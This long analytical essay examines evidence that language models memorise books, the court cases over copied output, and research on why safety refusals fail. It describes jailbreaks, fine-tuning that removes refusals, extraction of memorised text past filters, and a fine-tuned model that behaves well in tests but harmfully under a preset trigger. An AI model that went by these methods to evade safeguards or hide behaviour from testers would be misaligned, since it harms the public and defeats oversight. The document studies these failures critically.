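In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on either Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, or machine-written short stories, then tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Woolf led the models to reproduce about as much of the book as training on Murakami had. After the Murakami training, GPT-4o scored 72% and wrote a run of 425 words. Training on the machine-written stories barely raised the scores and produced almost no long runs. The researchers infer that fine-tuning gets models to reproduce books when it uses the kind of text they saw in pretraining, which almost certainly included Woolf but not the synthetic stories.

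This result counts against a simpler explanation, that any fine-tuning on this task weakens whatever stops a model from reciting. If that were the full explanation, fine-tuning on the synthetic stories should have led to recitation too. But besides being absent from pretraining, those stories are written in much simpler prose than Woolf's novels, and the test used only one book. Fine-tuning on human-written novels published after the models were trained would distinguish between the two explanations.

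Liu and colleagues also compared the models with each other. Scores for individual books were closely correlated (0.90 or more for every pair of models), and the models tended to reproduce the same words. The overlap between two models was 90% to 97% of the maximum expected, given how consistent each model's own output was. Liu and colleagues conclude that the three companies trained on much the same text. That is plausible, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. All three models received the same summaries, and most of the matching runs of words were short, so the models would also have agreed on any phrase that was easy to guess. Comparing only long runs would give more convincing evidence.

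The third comparison bears most directly on the claim that safety training hides material without removing it. Meta has released both the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so the researchers could test the model at each stage. The pretrained version scored as high as 92% on a book and wrote runs of up to 2,680 words. The post-trained version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, but its scores rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after the researchers fine-tuned it on Murakami. Scores on two French novels followed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning text was entirely in English.

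Nobody outside OpenAI can check what GPT-4o could recite before post-training, but the researchers measured this for Llama. Llama could recite the text before post-training, almost none of it appeared in the model's replies afterwards, and much of it reappeared after the model was trained on other books. In the commercial models, scores of around 80% always came with matching runs of several hundred words, so the highest scores are unlikely to come from short coincidental matches.

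The scores did not fully recover, however. Post-training may have erased part of the text, or the fine-tuning may have failed to bring it all back, and the experiment can't distinguish between these. The experiment also tests Meta's post-training as a whole, which taught the model to follow instructions as well as to refuse. The drop in scores may be due more to the instruction training. The result supports the view that post-training can suppress memorised text without removing it. It is weaker evidence about safety training in particular, and weaker still about whether training also suppresses behaviour such as flattering a user without removing it.

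Cooper describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. In 2024, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles, counting only matches of at least 50 tokens. Cooper agrees with Liu and colleagues on the general point, and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorisation.

It is harder to say where the companies got the books. Liu and colleagues searched two very large collections of web text for the longest runs from each book. On average, 61% of these runs had no exact match, but only 26% were missing when differences in capitals and punctuation were ignored. Even the lower figure is probably too high, because one of the paper's examples of a missing passage does appear in a collection, broken up by stray formatting. They also found that 80 of the 81 books were in at least one of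 two well-known pirated libraries. This is decent circumstantial evidence that developers trained on complete copies, as Liu and colleagues believe, but web pages could account for much of what the models memorised.

### How much of each book the models reproduced

A score of 85% to 90% usually reflects many short matches with the book, not a nearly complete copy. In the tests on unfamiliar authors, 77% of the words counted as covered were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Since the average score was 48.5%, runs of 50 or more words made up only about 2.7% of the average book (48.5% × 5.6%). For books by the author the models had been trained on, the figure was about 0.6%.

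The score can be misleading. The fine-tuned GPT-4o scored 47% on John Grisham's *The Client*, close to the average, but the longest run of matching text in any single reply was 20 words, too short to count as extraction by the usual standard. The score is fair for *Coraline*, where three-quarters of the covered words were in runs of more than 50 words, and those runs made up 69% of the book.

Cooper, who co-wrote the study by Ahmed and colleagues, published a detailed criticism of these scores in September 2026 after prospective plaintiffs asked about citing them in court. Cooper's main objection is that five words are far too few, because anyone writing fiction in English will produce many five-word phrases that also occur in somebody's novel.

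Pooling the replies makes this worse. A book of 300 passages yields 30,000 replies, about 100 times as much text as the book, and a phrase needs to appear in only one of them. If a common phrase has a 2% chance of appearing in any one reply, it has an 87% chance of appearing somewhere in 100 (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87). The phrase is then counted as covered everywhere it occurs in the book. A person who received all these replies could not read 85% of the novel from them, because the fragments would be scattered through far more text and sorting them out would require the original. Ahmed and colleagues, by contrast, scored a single continuous output.

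Pooling many replies is still a reasonable way to find out what a model has memorised, because any one reply may miss a passage, but it gives a poor estimate of what a user would receive.

Cooper also objected that the paper had no control to show how much of the score was coincidence. The researchers have since added two. They found an average coverage of 0.9% when they compared pairs of unrelated books directly, and 11.1% when they compared a book with everything a fine-tuned model had written about a different book. GPT-4o's score of 7.36% before fine-tuning is below the second average, so it is not evidence of memorisation. The averages of 35% and 49% after fine-tuning are well above that level.

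But 11.1% is probably too low a floor. A model prompted with a summary of the right book is given its characters, objects and events, so it will match more of the author's phrases even if it has never seen the text. The researchers removed any overlap of five words or more between prompt and reply, but if the summary contains four words of a phrase and the model guesses the fifth, the match still counts. The floor also varies with the prose. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's scores ranged from 3.5% for Annie Proulx's *Close Range* to 15.3% for Cheryl Strayed's *Wild*, perhaps because plainer writing contains more stock phrases.

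Liu and colleagues tested for such leaks by checking whether summaries that shared more with the original passage led to longer exact runs. They found almost no relationship. This is good evidence that the long runs did not come from the summaries, which was already fairly clear. It is little evidence about the runs of five to nine words that make up most of the score.

The fine-tuned models often recited a different passage from the one in the summary. This was true of 40% of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words, 21% of Gemini's and 14% of DeepSeek's. Summaries of 23 different passages in Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* all triggered the same passage. These cases are further evidence that the models had memorized the long runs, because a summary is unlikely to leak a passage it doesn't describe. The recited passage was usually similar in meaning to the one in the summary, which suggests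 that related text can trigger recall. A customer who fine-tunes a model to write in a certain style might therefore receive a page of somebody's novel without asking for it or noticing.

Google's filter pushed some scores in the other direction by blocking many of Gemini's replies on popular books. The effect shows mainly in the length of the runs. For *The Hunger Games*, Gemini scored higher than DeepSeek (67% against 57%), but its longest run was 76 words, compared with DeepSeek's 305. *The Kite Runner* shows the same pattern. A filter that stops long recitations but lets short phrases through would produce this pattern. However, the filter was inconsistent. It also reacted to *Sapiens*, but Gemini still produced a run of 445 words from that book.

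Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on *The Hunger Games*, with very different results. Ahmed and colleagues recovered 1% of the book, while Liu and colleagues report 67%. Fine-tuning may explain part of the difference, but the scoring must explain a lot of it, since even Gemini's longest exact run in the second study falls short of the 100 words that the first study required. (The first study joined runs across small gaps, so the two can't be compared exactly.)

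Cooper concludes that the evidence doesn't support the claim that fine-tuning lets users extract large parts of books in a form that could replace the originals. That seems right for the typical book in the study but too strong for *Coraline* and a few other bestsellers, although even there the long passages are scattered over many replies, and the paper doesn't report what the experiments cost. Neither score measures whether a partial copy harms an author's sales, which is a legal and economic question.

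A single run of 400 words is enough to support the claim that post-training leaves memorised text in place, and the study contains more than a dozen about that long. The claim therefore does not depend on the disputed percentages. How much the models keep is still an open question, but narrowing it down would not be very expensive. Liu and colleagues could score the replies they already have with *k* set to 37, and test the fine-tuned models on a few novels published after the models' training ended.

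## What courts have made of copied output and of the safeguards against it

If a model has memorised a book but rarely reproduces it, a court has to decide whether the stored text or the text users receive matters more. American judges have mostly looked at what users receive, which has helped companies with working safeguards. A German court held in November 2025 that memorised song lyrics are themselves unlawful copies. The largest American case, against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, is undecided.

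### Why output matters in copyright law

In the United States, a company that copies a work without permission can defend itself by showing fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the company took, and the effect on the work's market. A model's output is evidence about purpose and market effect. A model that recites novels could replace them, while one that writes new text serves a different purpose, which lawyers call transformative. A reply that reproduces a chapter can infringe copyright even if the training was fair use. EU law has no general fair use defence, only specific exceptions, such as one for the automated analysis of text. A European court may therefore have to decide whether text memorised in a model's parameters is a copy and, if so, whether an exception covers it.

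### *Google Books* and the two rulings of June 2025

The AI companies rely heavily on *Authors Guild v. Google*, usually called *Google Books*, which the federal appeals court for New York decided in 2015. Google had scanned millions of books and let people search them, but it displayed only short snippets and permanently blocked some of the text. The plaintiffs' researchers tried to piece books together from the snippets and, after a great deal of work, got up to 16% of a book in scattered fragments. The court held that these fragments were no substitute for the book. It also accepted that the risk of hackers stealing the full scans was plausible in theory, but found no evidence that Google's security was inadequate.

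Judge William Alsup applied similar reasoning in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in June 2025. He assumed, as the authors contended, that Anthropic's models kept compressed copies of their books. But the authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies, and Alsup noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and the user to prevent that. He compared this software to Google's limits on snippets and held that the training was fair use. If users had seen infringing output, he wrote, the authors "would have a different case". He did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion.

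Alsup had no reason to test the filter, since nobody claimed that anything had got past it. Ahmed and colleagues have since jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered most of a Harry Potter novel, so another author might now be able to sue over copied output, at least where determined users can extract it.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria considered tests in which the plaintiffs' experts tried to force Meta's Llama models to recite the plaintiffs' books. The experts got no more than 50 words from any book. Chhabria gave weight to Meta's measures against copying and found that nobody could use Llama to read the books. His finding is firmer than Alsup's, but it covers only those books and those prompts. Users can also retrain Llama models, which are open-weight. Liu and colleagues later fine-tuned one Llama model and recovered much of the text it had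 stopped reciting. Meta won partly because the plaintiffs offered little evidence of market harm, and Chhabria thought that authors with better evidence would often win.

### The articles in the *New York Times* complaint

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Exhibit J of its complaint contains 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from the newspaper's articles, typically when prompted with the article's opening. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had used "deceptive prompts", according to The Verge's *OpenAI claims the Times cheated to get ChatGPT to regurgitate articles*. OpenAI also said the results had taken tens of thousands of attempts.

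The two sides were still fighting over those attempts two years later. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked in March 2026 for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit, and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it. The success rate depends on how many attempts failed. A hundred successes in 200 tries would mean that the model readily reproduces text, whereas a hundred in 50,000 would be a rate of 0.2%. Either way, the matching passages are good evidence that the model had memorised them.

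The *Times* case is now combined in one proceeding with suits by authors and other news publishers. On 4 September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts are not in dispute. They filed their replies on 23 October. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. No ruling had been reported by early December.

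### What the experts got out of OpenAI's models

OpenAI (2026) describes four safeguards in the authors' part of the case. It removes duplicate text before training, adjusts the training process to discourage memorisation, trains models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filters their output. The filter checks replies against only some of the training text, chosen because OpenAI found it easier to extract in tests.

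OpenAI's lawyers say that a model "does not store any particular excerpt of training data during pretraining". A few pages later, they say that the company trains its models not to reproduce "any memorized training data". OpenAI calls memorisation highly atypical, but its description of what this training does is close to Liu and colleagues' claim that alignment hides memorised text from books.

On the other side, Authors Guild (2026) quotes an OpenAI presentation that said the training objective made the models "want to regurgitate" their training text. That describes the effect of pretraining, before the refusal training and the filter apply. The authors also say that the models reproduced their books for users, but the evidence is redacted in the public version of their brief.

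Experts for both sides ran their own extraction tests. The figures below come from two OpenAI briefs, one against the authors and the other, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), against the news publishers, so the plaintiffs might describe the same tests differently.

| Who ran the test | What they tried | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Prompts about 710 articles, more than 68,000 replies | No copied text |
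| OpenAI's expert | More than 9,400 adversarial prompts about 19 articles | 2.3% of the text on average |
| News publishers' experts | More than 250 million prompts, partly on non-public models | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |
| Authors' expert | More than 5.3 million prompts, mostly containing passages from the books | Copied text in 0.53% of attempts, and a longest passage of 1,899 words |

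The 68,000 clean replies are fairly strong evidence that prompts of that kind rarely produce copies. If the replies were independent, a true rate above about one in 23,000 (3 / 68,000) would probably have produced at least one copy. OpenAI's expert also searched 20 million real conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim copying from the news publishers' articles.

The results of the forced tests are less reassuring than OpenAI suggests. The *Times* alone bases its claims on about 6 million articles, and 2.5% of those would be 150,000. An average of 4.4% could also include some nearly complete copies. For example, if 95% of the affected articles yielded 2% of their text and the other 5% yielded half, the average would be 4.4% (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 50).

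OpenAI compares these results with *Google Books* and *Kadrey*, and the comparison with *Google Books* helps it more. The longest passage, from *A Game of Thrones*, is 0.62% of the book, far less than the 16% in *Google Books*, although Google's snippets were scattered and this passage is continuous. But the passage is about 38 times as long as anything the experts extracted in *Kadrey*. OpenAI therefore relies more than Meta did on the argument that the method was unrealistic.

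OpenAI's lawyers say that the authors' expert used techniques that "no user would ever employ" and that do not work in ChatGPT. But he sent his prompts through OpenAI's service for developers, which is also a commercial product with paying customers. No customer could have used the non-public models in the publishers' tests, so those results are evidence of what the models memorised but little evidence of what the public could obtain.

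Some users clearly want the text of articles. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the publishers list tools built on OpenAI's platform with names such as "Bypass Paywall" and "Remove Paywall". These tools may fetch articles from the web instead of drawing on the model's memory, so they are better evidence that users want the articles than that the model has memorised them.

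Stein may rule on training without deciding whether OpenAI's output infringes. The news publishers are pressing their output claims only against Microsoft for now, because they want him to resolve a motion for sanctions against OpenAI first. OpenAI argues that each output would need a separate analysis. Sag explains in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that the US Justice Department also urged the court in September to separate training from any infringing output.

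Claims about a model's output can also cover more than exact copying. Authors suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT's detailed summaries of their novels infringe. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that the summaries were like news summaries, which Stein had already found too different from the articles to infringe. He let the authors' claim proceed in October 2025. Copyright can protect a novel's plot and characters, but not the facts in a news story. A filter that looks for matching words would not catch a summary of a novel.

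### The test of realistic conditions

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, makes the fullest case for judging a model by its normal use. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he argues that a court should assess whether training is transformative from "outputs under realistic conditions". The brief formally supports neither side, though OpenAI has publicly quoted it among 20 briefs that back fair use. In his summary, *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, Sag says courts should ask what models ordinarily reproduce, "not what secrets the model might be keeping to itself". On this view, text that researchers extract with great effort is mostly irrelevant to fair use.

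Sag accepts that models may memorise a lot in absolute terms, and gives 0.001% of trillions of tokens as an illustration. For ten trillion tokens, that would be 100 million tokens, or about 700 novels' worth of text. Sag's argument therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI winning the dispute over how much its models have memorised.

It is hard to decide which conditions are realistic. A company that fine-tunes a model to write in a novelist's style falls somewhere between an ordinary user who asks ChatGPT for a recipe and a researcher who sends 5 million prompts. The company is using the service as the seller intended, yet Liu and colleagues found that this kind of fine-tuning can lead a model to reproduce passages from other writers' books. Sag's test would be more useful if it specified whether such customers count as ordinary users.

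The plaintiffs' supporters mostly want the court to look at training rather than output. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues that training is not transformative, that there is a real market for AI training licences, and that *Google Books* was a different kind of case. If that is right, authors lose money when a developer trains on their books without paying, and blocking copied output afterwards doesn't make up for it. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises the publishers' related argument that the defendants' own experts admit the models did not need news articles to learn general patterns.

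The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, takes a position between the two sides. It thinks training ChatGPT's models was probably fair, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). A model can copy a fetched page without having memorised it, so training it not to recite from memory would not necessarily prevent this kind of copying.

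### The Westlaw ruling

A September 2026 ruling by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, gives the plaintiffs some help. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had used editorial summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a search engine for lawyers. The search engine returned only passages from court opinions, which are not copyrighted, so its users never received the summaries. The court still ruled against ROSS. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that ROSS aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the material for a very similar purpose.

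So output that contains no copied text does not guarantee fair use. But the ruling does not bind the court in New York, and the judges stressed that ROSS's system was not generative AI. OpenAI can also argue that a general chatbot competes with a novel much less directly than one legal search engine competes with another. The ruling is more useful to the news publishers than to the novelists, because the publishers say that ChatGPT answers the questions that used to bring readers to their sites.

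### Song lyrics in Munich and California

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs (*GEMA v. OpenAI*). Users could get all or much of the lyrics by asking ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. It held that the models' parameters contained the lyrics and that storing them there was reproduction under copyright law, which the exception for text and data mining did not cover. It also held that ChatGPT's replies infringed copyright and that OpenAI was responsible for them, rejecting the company's argument that its users were. The judgment was not final when the court announced it. OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

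If the memorised text is itself an unlawful copy, training the model to refuse requests for lyrics does not remove that copy. Refusals could still make the copy harder to prove, because GEMA got its evidence by asking the model for lyrics. If the model refused, a plaintiff would probably need a jailbreak or fine-tuning to extract them. Under the Munich court's reasoning, it should not matter that ordinary users never use either. A week before the Munich ruling, however, an English judge held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it was trained on.

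In California, Anthropic and a group of music publishers reached an agreement on copied output. The publishers had sued in 2023, alleging that Claude reproduced lyrics when users asked for them and sometimes when they did not. In one example, a request for a song about the death of Buddy Holly allegedly produced lines from Don McLean's "American Pie". A safeguard that only detects requests for existing lyrics would miss a request like this.

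In January 2025 a judge approved an agreement under which Anthropic would keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models. The promise about new models is useful because a safeguard can disappear when a company replaces one model with another. The agreement does not require that the safeguards never fail, which would be hard to guarantee, but Anthropic must investigate and respond if the publishers report that they are failing. Anthropic did not admit liability, and the agreement left open whether the training was lawful.

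### Does a safeguard count if a determined user can undo it?

American courts have not settled how to treat a model that behaves well for nearly everyone but reproduces most of a novel for someone who jailbreaks it. *Google Books* and *Kadrey* come closest. In both, the judges considered how much text determined users had managed to extract and found it too little to matter, so they did not have to rule on such a model.

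The best argument for the companies is that copyright protects authors from losing sales to copies. Few people who want a novel will send hundreds of automated prompts to get an imperfect version, since the prompts can cost far more than the book. A person who defeats a safeguard also bears some responsibility for the result, as does someone who photocopies a whole library book. And if the law gave companies credit only for unbreakable safeguards, they would have less reason to build any.

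Authors can answer that the company made the copy, profits from it and can weaken the safeguard at any time. One skilled person could extract a book and post it online, where anyone could read it without using the model. Extraction can be cheap and need no jailbreak, as Ahmed and colleagues found with Gemini and Grok. Fair use is a defence, so the company bears the ultimate burden of proving it. Authors also can't easily check a safeguard that only the company can inspect.

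The companies seem to have the better argument about ordinary chatbot use, where the tests in New York found hardly any copying. Their argument is weaker for services sold to developers, who have more control over the model and may receive copied text without trying to. A court could account for both situations by asking how much text a user can get, at what cost, and whether it would replace a purchase. That approach would work poorly for dangerous information, because a few copied pages rarely reduce an author's sales much, while one usable set of weapon instructions could be enough for an attack.

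## Why refusals give way: studies of altered models and the explanations offered

Liu and colleagues used fine-tuning to recover novels that commercial models had stopped reciting. Other researchers had found in 2023 that fine-tuning also weakens refusals of dangerous requests, sometimes without the customer intending it. Later experiments measured the altered models' knowledge and tested whether they still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. These results help test researchers' explanations for why refusals fail.

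### Fine-tuning through the companies' own services

The first well-known result came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They altered GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and tested it on 330 requests of kinds that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the worst possible harm score to 1.8% of the replies before fine-tuning and 88.8% after fine-tuning on a few harmful examples. The fine-tuning cost very little, and OpenAI's screening of customers' training data did not stop it.

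Fine-tuning the model on ordinary examples of helpful replies, as a well-meaning customer might, also raised the share of replies with the worst score from 5.5% to 31.8%. In the same test, the share for Meta's Llama 2 rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. A company that adapts a model for use in schools could therefore weaken the model's refusals without noticing, especially if it tests only how well the model teaches.

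Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, and by June 2025 OpenAI's fine-tuning service seems to have improved. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on ordinary examples and infers from the outcome that OpenAI had added guardrails. The paper can't explain how they work because OpenAI discloses little about them. At about the same time, deliberate attempts to remove safeguards still succeeded. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic complied fully with requests for help with serious crimes. The new checks are therefore probably better at protecting careless customers than at stopping malicious ones.

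According to its developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI now tests every fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many replies in any category fail. Microsoft screens the customer's training data for harmful content, then tests the resulting model before the customer can use it.

Testing the finished model is a better check than screening its training data, since harmless data can also weaken refusals. But a test covers only the kinds of requests it includes. OpenAI's 13 categories don't include copying copyrighted text, so a model that recites a novel could pass. An altered model can also behave well in the test and badly elsewhere. Qi and colleagues made one in 2023 that gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% under a condition they had set in advance. *Detecting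 adversarial fine-tuning* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) proposes an AI auditor that compares the models before and after fine-tuning and also inspects the training data, which gives it more evidence than a fixed set of questions would.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products the company is retiring, it stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting fine-tuning jobs from remaining customers on 6 January 2027. It does not cite safety as a reason. Customers can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the original models.

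### What remains in a model that has stopped refusing

Fine-tuning might make a model unable to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or the model might still distinguish them but refuse less often. Both would lower the refusal rate, so researchers can't tell which happened from that rate alone.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model refuses harmful requests separately from whether its internal activity distinguishes them from harmless ones. The researchers made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight models, using only harmless training data. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. The researchers then fitted a probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's internal activity,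 to each original model and applied it unchanged to the altered versions.

When applied at the end of the user's request, the probe worked as well as before in every version. Given one harmful and one harmless request, it ranked the harmful one higher at least 99.8% of the time, even in a model that now answered 92% of harmful requests. But slightly later, at the last point before the model begins its reply, the probe typically missed 39% of the harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. The more a model's compliance had risen, the weaker the probe's reading was at that point (a rank correlation of −0.87).

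Some of that weakening is unrelated to safety. Cao and colleagues fitted another probe to detect whether a request was long, and its reading also weakened just before the reply, but this weakening followed the loss of refusals much less closely.

These results are good evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data mostly breaks the link between detecting harm and refusing, while the detection survives. Similarly, in the Llama experiment with books, much of the text that had disappeared from the model's replies returned after fine-tuning. However, a probe shows what information a model's internal activity contains, not whether the model uses it. The harmful requests also came from standard test collections, where the bad intent is usually obvious, so the same probe might do worse on the neutral technical questions that caused trouble for o3.

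It is still hard to predict which harmless training data will make a model less safe. Cao and colleagues found that training on general instructions usually weakened refusals, while training on maths problems had little effect on seven of the eight models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after training on maths problems, including in Llama 3.1 8B, one of those seven models. The two studies used different training settings and tests, which may explain the disagreement. Customers can't yet assume that fine-tuning on a harmless subject is safe.

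### The safety gap

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, has tried to measure how much danger refusals are holding back. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, first estimate a model's effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = (share of knowledge questions answered correctly) × (share of dangerous requests answered).

The safety gap is this figure for a model without its refusals minus the figure for the same model with them. The knowledge questions are multiple-choice and harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. For biology, the results for Meta's Llama 3 models before and after fine-tuning on harmful examples were as follows, with the gap calculated from the published scores:

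| Model size (parameters) | Knowledge questions right | Dangerous requests answered, unaltered | Dangerous requests answered, altered | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |

The gap roughly doubles from the smallest model to the largest. About half of that growth comes from greater knowledge, and the rest comes from the large altered models answering more of the requests. Removing the refusals changed the knowledge scores by no more than a point, so Meta's safety training seems to have left the knowledge intact, as the critics' second claim holds. A developer that tests only the finished product would see almost none of this, because the largest unaltered model looks about as safe as the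 smallest.

The 70-billion-parameter model breaks the pattern because it already answered 18% of the dangerous requests before anyone altered it. Its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B, answered 39%, with a gap of only 0.34. The smallest model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered 74%, more than it did after fine-tuning, so its gap was negative. A small gap can therefore mean that a model contains little dangerous knowledge or that it refused too few requests before it was altered.

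Commercial models differ in the same way. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI tested four 2024 models on dangerous chemistry requests, apparently without a jailbreak. GPT-4o answered 50% of them, while OpenAI's o1, which had about the same knowledge of chemistry, answered fewer than 15%. GPT-4o is the model in most of the suicide lawsuits and in the Nelson case. This result makes it easier to believe that the model would comply on other dangerous subjects without a jailbreak, though it doesn't confirm what the plaintiffs say about those conversations.

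The safety gap is a rough measure. A model that knew nothing but answered every request would still score 0.25, because random guessing gets 25% of the four-choice questions right. The formula also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues accept that this may overstate the danger. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's other abilities. The smallest Llama's score on harmless trivia fell from 80% to 58%, though the largest lost only five points, and another way of removing refusals barely lowered the score. Neither factor in the formula measures whether a person could carry out the instructions, which is where the novices in the laboratory trial mostly failed.

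On 22 April 2026, researchers from a Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism centre showed altered models to members of the US House of Representatives in a closed session, according to a Politico report reprinted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026). "Jailbroken" is a loose term here, because the models' refusals had been switched off and the researchers did not need clever wording. In the researchers' own test, an ordinary model refused to plan an attack on a public celebration, and an altered one wrote step-by-step instructions. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said that a model took under three seconds to give him instructions for kidnapping a member of Congress.

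The session showed lawmakers that such models are easy to get and will answer. It was much weaker evidence that the answers would work, because the report mentions no expert check like the one the Government Accountability Office made of its attack plans. The organisers concealed the models' names, so nobody else can repeat the test.

### Competing goals and gaps in coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers the most influential explanation of jailbreaks. It argues that safety training fails for two reasons. The first is that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a request can make these goals conflict. Refusing is then the safe reply but a poor one by the other two standards. The second is that safety training covers far fewer situations than pretraining. A model may understand a request in a form that its safety examples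 never included, and it then answers as if it had no safety training.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by using them to design new jailbreaks for GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The jailbreaks worked on all 32 requests drawn from the companies' safety tests, and on more than 96% of the requests overall. When the researchers changed the feature that should matter under their theory, two of the jailbreaks stopped working. This is better evidence than an explanation made up after the fact, because they used the theory to predict what would succeed.

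They scored only whether a reply was on topic, not whether it was accurate or useful. The models are also more than three years old. Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict between goals lies in the training itself. The later evidence is mixed. In the NBC News test, GPT-5 refused every time and the smaller GPT-5-mini complied about half the time. But OpenAI had also changed its method of safety training by then, so size may not explain the difference.

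The idea of gaps in coverage is also very flexible, because almost any failure can count as a situation that the safety examples missed. It would be more useful if researchers could use it to predict which untested kinds of request a particular model will answer. A company that knows its own safety examples could try this.

### The first few words of a reply

Another explanation is that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this shallow alignment. The chat version of Llama 2 began its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases 96% of the time. A few opening words also gave the pretrained version, which had no safety training, most of the benefit of that training. It gave harmful answers to 69% of such requests, but to only 2% to 16%, depending on the phrase,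 when the researchers made its replies begin with a stock refusal.

The probability of a harmful reply is a product of two factors:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening).

Suppose safety training cuts the chance that a model begins to comply with a harmful request from 50% to 0.1%, but leaves a 90% chance that it goes on to give a harmful reply once it has begun. The overall chance of a harmful reply falls from 45% to 0.09%, which looks excellent in a test. But if anything gets the model past the opening of its reply, the chance is 90%. Qi and colleagues compared the word predictions of pretrained and chat models and found that they differed mostly in the first few words of a reply.

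Fine-tuning provides the best evidence that the first words of a reply matter, because it changed those words in Llama 2's replies much more than the later ones. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers to 89% of test requests. Limiting how far the first five tokens could change reduced this to 5%. The result fits the later finding by Cao and colleagues that the signal of harm weakens just before the reply starts.

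However, the explanation rests largely on two small models from 2023 and early 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but cites the 2024 paper for this. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first words of their visible replies may matter less. The explanation also doesn't cover replies that begin safely and still become harmful, which some of the lawsuits describe. ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam Raine crisis resources and information about suicide methods in the same reply, and allegedly warned Sam Nelson before it suggested a dose.

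### Judging the request instead of the answer

In OpenAI's own explanation, which Yuan and colleagues drew from o3's two answers about pyrotechnics, refusal training had taught the model to react to the apparent intent of a request and neglect the danger of the answer. The refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues found support this explanation, since they are also cues in the wording of requests.

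The diagnosis fits well with cases in which users got answers after giving a harmless reason or softening a question, as Raine and Nelson allegedly did. It doesn't explain why a fine-tuned model answers requests whose bad intent is obvious. OpenAI also had an interest in blaming its old training method, because it published the diagnosis alongside a new one that it was about to release.

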